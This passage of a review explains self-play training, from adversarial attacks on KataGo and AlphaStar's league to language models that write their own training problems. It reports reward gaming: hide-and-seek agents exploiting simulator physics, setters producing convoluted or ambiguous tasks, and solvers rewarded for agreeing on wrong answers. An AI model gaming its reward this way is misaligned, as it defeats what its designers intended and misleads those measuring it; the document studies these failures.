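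Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In the first of these, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until it beat the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest in self-play, and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The second defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

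New or retrained adversaries beat all of them:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same group. After the nine rounds, another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had used less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that didn't involve rings. In it, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then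 couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version.

With the network design ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely one. A program that plays only opponents of its own strength, which judge positions the same way it does, may never need to build these rings or attack them. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo played a great many games against ring attacks during the nine rounds. It learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, yet it lost to the next variation. The variations look almost the same to a person, and an experienced player can easily teach a beginner to defend against all of them, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

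A much larger set of attacks might teach it. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited the number of attacks KataGo could practise on.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

Two reports from 2026 illustrate the gap between a Go program's strength in ordinary play and its resistance to moves chosen to confuse it. In July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), reported that KataGo ran on four graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, and that Shin lost the first game. He won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean reporter 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could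 now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a controlled test, but it matches what the researchers found.

In game theory, a player's exploitability measures their worst case. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent could do better than the value of the game, and it is zero at equilibrium. In the coin game described earlier, a Hider who always uses the left hand gives up one coin per round instead of 2/3, so the exploitability is 1/3. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability, but it must be large because an adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium. KataGo's training evidently stopped far short of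 it, even though its results against ordinary opponents kept improving.

Go programs might be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a different kind of brittleness in self-play programs for small poker games and several other tasks. An adversary removed some of the program's available actions at chosen moments. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and longer training did not fix the weakness. This test is less direct than the Go attacks because removing legal actions changes the game, whereas KataGo's adversaries won under the normal rules.

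The rules of Go determined the winner of every training game correctly, so KataGo's weakness did not come from faulty scoring. A program learns from self-play about the situations that its own games reach, and it can win those games yet still play badly in other positions. A reward model can similarly become unreliable when a policy produces outputs unlike those that people labelled. Both research groups suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as a StarCraft program did, or using methods designed to approach equilibrium. One such method has worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's, but neither group tried these alternatives on KataGo.

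## Hide-and-seek and StarCraft: training against many opponents

In chess and Go, both copies of a self-play program learn the same skill, whereas in hide-and-seek the two sides have different roles and can use the objects around them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek and tracked how each side responded to the other.

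### Six phases of hide-and-seek

The game takes place in a simulated physical world, in a square arena 18 metres across. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, and nobody scores during that time. At each later step, the hiders get 1 point if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. A player who strays too far outside the arena loses 10 points. Players get no points for touching boxes or ramps.

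All the players shared one neural network, but each acted only on what it could see. Their strategies changed in this order:

| Games played so far | Who changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early games | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp up to the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building |
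| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps away. But players move by applying a force to themselves, and in the simulator they can do this even when they aren't on the ground. A seeker standing on a box can therefore grab it and move with it, a trick the researchers called box surfing.

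In timing tests, the standard setup took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the fourth phase of this curriculum, and runs that learned from a quarter as much data per update never reached it. The curriculum also depended on variation in the arena. Only four phases appeared without walls, and only two appeared when each side also had just one player.

Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards a learner for finding something new. Their version gave players larger rewards for reaching states of the arena they had rarely encountered. Players moved the boxes a lot when a "state" meant only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything a player could observe. Intrinsic motivation therefore worked best when someone had chosen which details mattered, whereas competition gave players a reason to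 use the boxes without anyone having to make that choice.

The skills did not transfer well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek players on five tests of memory and building, and compared them with players trained from scratch or by intrinsic motivation. The hide-and-seek players did slightly better on three. But although hiders had built forts during the game, the hide-and-seek players learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than players starting from scratch.

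Players also found errors in the simulator. OpenAI wrote that this happens "quite often", and the technology site Packt Hub lists several cases from OpenAI's announcement. Some hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, and seekers sometimes launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away forever. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues hoped they would build large forts around it, but the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in.

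The scoring rule correctly registered who was visible, but it didn't distinguish intended strategies from exploits. Box surfing was an exploit, so the last two of the six phases exist only because of a quirk in the simulator. Baker and colleagues think this arena probably won't produce a seventh phase.

### Learning from the latest opponent or from all of them

An earlier OpenAI project showed that it matters which version of an opponent a learner faces. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in four contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A body that can't stand almost never wins by chance, so they also rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, and phased this reward out over the first 10–15% of training. Training each player against its opponent's latest version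 led to disengagement, in which one side got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

Older opponents also help with cycling, such as the endless round of rock, paper and scissors. Suppose a player replies to the opponent's whole history instead of only the latest move, choosing whichever move would have scored best against all past moves together. Let it face a copy of itself, start with rock and keep its last move if there is a tie. It plays one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks and so on, with each run after the papers three moves longer than the one before. The total number of moves grows much faster than the runs do, so each new run changes the overall shares less:

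| Moves so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 53% | 16% | 32% |
| 166 | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| 15,151 | 33.3% | 34.0% | 32.7% |

The shares approach the equilibrium of one third each. This method is called fictitious play. George Brown proposed it around 1950, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts.

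Only the average of the player's moves converges to the equilibrium. By the 166th move, the player has just chosen paper 30 times in a row, so an opponent who noticed could beat it with scissors. To play the equilibrium, the player would have to pick at random from all its past moves.

Convergence can also be slow. In this example the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of moves, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many moves. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a game of ten options per player. The error in that game shrinks no faster than 1/∛t, so making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many moves. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) showed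 that convergence can be slower still, with a power of t as close to zero as one likes.

### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They choose from three races with different units, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game takes thousands of actions. Many strategies beat one another in loops, so ordinary self-play tends to cycle through them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious play with neural networks, which trains each new network against a mixture of all earlier ones, did not produce strong players.

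One problem was wasted practice, because a learner wins nearly every game against most of its old opponents. Another was that the learner rarely meets the few opponents that can beat it. If only one of the 900 players in the history can beat the learner, the learner meets it in one game out of 900.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore gave some players the job of finding weaknesses. Main agents try to beat everyone. Main exploiters look for ways to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, much as a sparring partner can be useful by practising a single attack. (A later proposal borrows these roles for overseeing AI systems.)

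All of them began as networks trained to imitate human games. From time to time, each added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent, and exploiters could then return to the imitation network to look for something new:

| Player | Opponents | When it adds a copy | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
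| Main exploiter (one per race) | Current main agents, with some games against their earlier copies while it wins less than 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four when it adds a copy |

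When choosing among past players, the league favours difficult ones. If x is the learner's chance of beating opponent B, the probability of playing B is:

P(B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all available opponents), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵃ

The exponent a sets how strongly the choice leans towards hard opponents. An opponent that the learner always beats is never chosen. For learners that are struggling, Vinyals and colleagues used f(x) = x(1 − x) instead, which is the variance formula from the first section and favours evenly matched opponents. With three opponents, the choices work out as follows:

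| Learner's chance of winning | All equally likely | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

A small experiment with language models also suggests that very hard opponents can be a poor choice. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compared four ways of choosing opponents on maths problems. Gradually moving to harder opponents gave the best score, 0.878, and always choosing the hardest gave the lowest of the four, 0.861. Training a model alone gave 0.857. The gaps are small, and one of the four methods trained for longer than the others.

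### What the league achieved

Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The three main agents then played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. They reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The network trained only on human games ranked above 84%.

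Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed in a smaller setup with one map and one race. They first trained main agents without exploiters and varied only how they chose opponents. Higher ratings mean stronger play, and the last column gives the lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training:

| Choice of opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
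|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained by self-play against its latest version was almost as strong as one trained against the best mixture of opponents, but it forgot how to beat some of its old opponents. Training only against past players prevented this but made the agent much weaker overall.

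Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test opponents included league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had trained with exploiters. But the exploiters seem to have made the main agents more consistent. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops that included at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone.

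Human games mattered even more than exploiters. Without human games, the rating in the smaller setup fell from 1,540 to 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer player. A learner that knows only how to fight on the ground will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of actions needed to use them well. AlphaZero could start from random moves, but AlphaStar's automatic curriculum worked only because human games supplied a wide range of strategies.

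The server results also don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone studying it for weaknesses, since opponents didn't know whom they were playing. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, said he could still spot weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this more directly in the fighting game Street Fighter, by freezing trained players and letting new learners and people look for ways to beat them. League training made the players more robust, but they remained exploitable.

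When strategies beat one another in loops, it is also harder to say which player is best. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained a league on a card game and found that the player with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents, because some players beat weak opponents by wide margins while others narrowly beat everyone.

### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the number of opponents a learner needs depends on its skill. They picture a game's strategies arranged in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in loops. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because very bad players all lose in much the same way and very good ones have few weaknesses left to exploit.

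The middle can be enormous. Players could use their first moves as a code to identify themselves, then look up in a table which of them should win, and the other would lose on purpose. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible this way, including a loop through every strategy. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such identities, and Go allows at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would play like this, but the construction proves that no program could feasibly work through every loop in Go.

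In a simplified version of the picture, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose a learner trains until it beats a set of opponents that includes a whole layer. Its new strategy can't be in a lower layer, because it would lose, or in the same layer, because it would have to beat itself, so it must be in a higher layer. Beating only part of a layer doesn't guarantee this. If the only opponent plays rock, a learner can beat it with paper without getting better at the game.

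A learner that starts above the widest part therefore needs fewer opponents, and the number falls as it improves. This helps explain why AlphaZero, whose search made its play stronger from the start, could train against only itself. But measuring the width of a layer requires examining every possible line of play, which is infeasible in a large game, so the theory can't be used to work out how many opponents to use.

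Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea by sampling about 1,000 players of varied strength for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled, but large enough groups reached the strongest players in almost every case. No group was large enough in an artificial game made entirely of loops, and a single opponent was enough in one without loops.

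The attack on KataGo doesn't fit the layered version, because a strategy from near the bottom defeated one from near the top. Covering the strategies at a program's own level therefore may not expose all its weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against a league, its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. The aim is to win more from weak opponents, but a wider mix like this could also prepare a program for bad moves it would never meet in self-play.

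## Programs that set tasks for other programs

In the contests described so far, the rules of a game set each player's task. Many skills have no such game, so the learner needs another source of tasks. One option is to train a second program to choose them, with a reward that discourages both easy tasks and impossible ones.

### Alice and Bob

One way to guarantee that a task is possible is to make the setter do it first. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes two programs, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world. Alice acts for a while, then stops. In one version, Bob must then return the world to its starting state. In the other, the world resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped.

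If Alice takes a steps and Bob takes b steps, their rewards are:

Bob's reward = −γb

Alice's reward = γ max(0, b − a)

The constant γ only scales the rewards. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and if Bob fails, b is the number of steps Alice left unused.

Suppose the limit is 80 steps and γ is 1. If Alice walks 10 steps to a place Bob can't find, Bob uses up the other 70 and Alice earns the difference, 60. If Alice needs 30 steps to reach such a place, Bob has only 50 left and Alice earns 20. If Bob is as quick as Alice, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore earns most by setting the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, which tends to be only slightly beyond Bob's ability.

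One test used a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. Alice's early tasks involved none of these objects, and later ones involved one, then two, then three. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues made Alice act at random, the tasks never involved more than one object. In a simpler test, a hallway of 25 positions, a random Alice helped Bob at first but later held Bob back by never setting long walks.

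This practice was meant to prepare Bob for tasks with rare rewards. In one of them, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved this task, but Bob learned it about as fast as the best exploration methods of the time. These comparisons count only attempts at the final task, not practice with Alice.

Practice also had to resemble the final task, which always began with the maze's light off. When most practice mazes began with the light on, Alice would turn it off, and Bob learned to turn it on by undoing this. In this setting, the undo version worked well and the repeat version did poorly.

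Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that if neither player can improve further, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. If he were slow on some route, Alice could gain reward by setting it as a task. The argument applies to small worlds that the players can fully reverse or reset. It also implies that the curriculum ends once Bob knows every route, because Alice then gets no reward.

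### Rewarding regret

A setter that builds a world instead of acting in it can't complete its own tasks to prove that they are possible. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a setter that placed the start, goal and obstacles in a maze. When its reward was the negative of the learner's score, the setter produced mazes whose goals were unreachable.

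Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver and rewards the setter for regret:

Regret = second solver's score − learner's score

In decision theory, regret is the difference between how well a choice did and how well the best choice would have done. Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated maze, so PAIRED estimates it with the second solver's best score over several attempts, then subtracts the learner's average score.

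Here is an example with three tasks and invented scores:

| Task | Learner | Second solver | Hostile setter's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hostile setter chooses the walled-off goal, and the setter rewarded for regret chooses the short maze. Once the learner also scores 0.8 on that maze, the regret falls to zero and the setter needs a harder maze to get a reward. Making the next maze much harder may reduce that reward, because solvers score more for reaching the goal quickly. If the second solver gets only 0.5 on a long maze that the learner fails completely, the regret is 0.5, less than it was for the short maze. The setter's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the second solver can do and the learner can't.

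Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed and that none of the learners had seen. The table gives success rates on two of the hardest, with ten attempts in each of five training runs:

| Source of training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile setter | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, although its learners still failed most of the time. Its training mazes began with few obstacles and short paths and became more complex as the solvers improved. In another test, the setter pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the limit on its force. Once the limit was gone, the hostile setter drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's setter kept the task solvable.

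In their theory behind PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues also explain why regret is a better target than the worst score. Suppose one policy scores 0 in both of two worlds, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The first policy has the better worst score, 0 compared with −1, even though it is useless. But its worst regret is 100, because it could have scored 100 in the first world, while the second policy's worst regret is only 1. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the worst regret selects a policy that succeeds in every world where success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the scores for success and failure are far enough apart.

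PAIRED's learner minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches equilibrium, but nothing guarantees that it will. The estimate of regret also depends on the second solver. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both solvers, its measured regret is zero, the same as for a maze whose goal is walled off.

### Language models that write their own problems

For a language model, the tasks are usually written problems, and the setter needs a way to find the right answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model as both setter and solver and had it write short Python programs. Running a program on an input gives its output, so Python supplies the answer. In each task, the solver has to predict a program's output for a given input, find an input that makes a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs.

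The setter's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if all of them fail. This reward is highest for problems that the solver almost never gets right. Training on these programs raised the average maths score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, even though none of the tasks were maths problems. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network.)

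Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside check so that a model could write maths problems in ordinary language. They started with two copies of one model, a setter and a solver, and trained them in turn. For each new problem, the solver writes ten answers, and the most common one becomes the official answer. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the setter's reward is:

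1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

This is highest when half the answers match. If the most common answer is correct, that means the solver succeeds half the time, where the variance p(1−p) is also at its peak. The two methods reward the same problem quite differently:

| Share of answers that are correct (Absolute Zero) or match the most common one (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
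| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero also penalizes the setter for writing many similarly worded questions in one batch. The setter then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree. The solver earns 1 for giving the most common of those answers and 0 for anything else. If five answers are 12 and the other five are all different, the solver learns to answer 12, even if that is wrong.

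After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained setter raised it to 45.0, so over a third of the gain didn't require training the setter. Without the filter, the model's average on general reasoning tests was 26.7 instead of 31.2, partly because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or has no answer.

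### Why R-Zero stops improving

R-Zero's gains did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third round and fell to 46.5 in the fourth, while the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer run in which the 4-billion-parameter model had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost its starting score.

One possible cause is that the official answers got worse, because the most common answer is more often wrong on harder questions. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that 79% of the official answers were correct in the first round and that the share then declined.

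Li and colleagues found that another cause was the setter repeating its questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the setter can reuse questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only wording, so it can miss repetition between puzzles that share few words but need the same calculation, such as one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% during training, while R-Zero's repetition penalty fell.

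R-Diverse keeps a record of all past questions and penalises the setter for writing new ones that resemble them. To compare the underlying calculation, it has another model turn each question into a short program and then measures how similar the programs are. The solver also practises some old questions alongside the new ones, so that it doesn't forget how to do them. With these changes, the model improved for all five rounds:

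| Version, after five rounds | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse without the record of past questions | 49.6 |
| R-Diverse without the comparison of programs | 50.5 |
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |

R-Diverse still used the most common answer as the official one, which suggests that repetition did more damage than wrong answers. But Li and colleagues didn't fully separate the two effects, because more varied questions could also have changed how often the most common answer was right. By the end, GPT-4o still judged 53% of the new questions equivalent to earlier ones, down from 59%.

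Li and colleagues also tested whether the questions formed a curriculum, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The first round's solver got 55% of that round's questions right but only 41% of the fifth round's, so the questions got harder. The solver that each setter trained against got 47% to 51% of that setter's new questions right. Difficulty therefore rose with the solver's ability, as it does automatically in chess self-play.

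Other work has tried to keep questions varied or to improve the reward. Vocabulary dropout (Dineen et al., 2026) randomly blocks some of the words the setter could use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several solvers and adds a reward for questions on which they disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not require a tool or help the solver learn to use one.

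### Problems for a proof checker

A proof checker removes the problem of wrong answers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean to study whether a model could keep improving through self-play over a much longer run than in earlier work.

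They started with 3,323 maths problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and tried to solve as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, generates easier problems related to the unsolved ones, so that the solver has some successes to learn from. Copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, take three roles:

- The setter, which Bailey and colleagues call the Conjecturer, reads an unsolved problem and writes a simpler statement that might help to prove it.
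- The solver makes eight attempts to prove each original problem and each new statement, and Lean checks them.
- The guide scores how relevant and how clear each new statement is.

The solver learns from its correct proofs, but only for problems it solves at most half the time. The setter learns from this reward:

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide rates relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 0 or 1, depending on whether the statement includes unnecessary assumptions. R_guide is then:

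relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

R_guide is zero if its total is negative or if the statement's complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a fairly clear statement in two of eight attempts, and the guide rates its relevance 4, its complexity 1 and its redundancy 0. Then R_solve is 0.75, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the setter earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before the rewards are rescaled for training. An equally hard statement with a complexity of 3 would earn the setter nothing.

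After about 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per problem. The larger model made only about 13,000 attempts in total and did not train on these problems during the test. The result therefore shows how much a small model can gain from long practice on a fixed set of problems, but doesn't establish that the smaller model is the better prover in general.

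Bailey and colleagues compared Self-Guided Self-Play with ordinary reinforcement learning, which shows more clearly what the new problems added. They tuned three ordinary methods and used the best as their baseline. They fitted a curve to each method's results to estimate the share of problems it would eventually solve, and this estimate was 7% higher for Self-Guided Self-Play than for the baseline. The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in about 4 million outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these after 8 million outputs.

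Without the guide, the setter learned to write convoluted statements. Over 80% of its conclusions joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% in the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The setter was still rewarded because the solver could prove some of these statements, but training on them did not help the solver with the original problems.

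This collapse lowered the final score only slightly. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and repeated fits to random halves of the data varied by about 1.1 percentage points. The version with the guide was still ahead throughout training. Showing the setter the unsolved problems mattered more. With neither the unsolved problems nor the guide, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A setter that was shown the problems but never trained did better, although the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote.

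The solver can also stop the setter from learning. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and it began to give nearly the same answer every time. Most problems then had a success rate of either 0 or 1, so the setter received almost no reward and could not improve. This failure, called disengagement, removed the entire benefit of the new problems.

Lean determined correctly whether the solver had proved each statement, but not whether the statement was worth proving. The guide assessed that, using standards that came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read the problems produced in a long trial and changed the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The final instructions specifically mark down conclusions that join unrelated claims with "or". The guide did not learn during the main run, so a new kind of useless problem could still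 score highly. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that learns which statements help.

### Filtering tasks before training on them

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated which tasks enter training from how the system scores the answers, since the two usually change together. They used a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. In the others, anything in a readable format got through.

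They also varied the rewards. The solver earned a reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same task. The setter earned more when the solver failed, and this calculation used either Python's output or the output that the setter itself claimed was right. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language. After training it was:

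| Filter | Setter's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Actual output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Actual output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Actual output | Actual output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Actual output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
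| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every filtered run learned and every unfiltered run collapsed, whatever the rewards. A reward for agreement can give bad tasks high scores instead of the low scores that would make up for them. Suppose the solver gives sixteen answers to a task and twelve are the same. Each of the twelve earns 12/16, or 0.75, while an answer that appears only once earns 1/16. Training makes the common answer more common whether or not it is right. When all sixteen agree, each earns the maximum of 1 and the updates stop.

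A solver's answers to the same task agree most easily when the task has no definite answer. If a program always gives the same output, the solver usually has to trace the program to answer consistently, because different mistakes lead to different answers. If the output changes from run to run, there is nothing to trace, and the solver can give the same stock answer every time. Rewarding agreement therefore gives bad tasks higher rewards than good ones. Within about 200 training steps of the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers almost always agreed and were almost never right.

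Rewarding the actual output did not prevent collapse on unfiltered Python either, for a different reason. The setter wrote programs whose output depended on the random order in which Python stores some data, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. Even a solver that understood such a program couldn't reliably predict the output, so it learned nothing useful from the reward.

The toy language doesn't allow programs like these. Its solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy without a filter when they were rewarded for matching the actual output, because the language ruled out ambiguous answers. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, since they could agree on a wrong number even when a right one existed. These results show that ambiguous tasks make agreement easier to exploit, but that rewarding agreement can fail without them.

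Among the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose setter used the actual output collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this setter wrote cleaner programs, so the solver reached a shared answer sooner. This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, and they didn't test the two explanations separately.

Letting even a small share of faulty programs through the filter caused damage that ordinary tests could miss. Pu and colleagues let through a share of the programs that should have failed, and measured how far the solver's agreement exceeded its accuracy during training. With 5% let through, this gap grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. With 40% let through, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004. Accuracy on a broader set of tests was still 0.329,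 slightly above its starting value of 0.313, because that set included easier and less related problems.

Strict filtering also left the solver short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the setter's outputs entered the training pool, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the old tasks. Loosening the filter did not help, even when Pu and colleagues waited 150 steps before letting in 5% of the failing programs.

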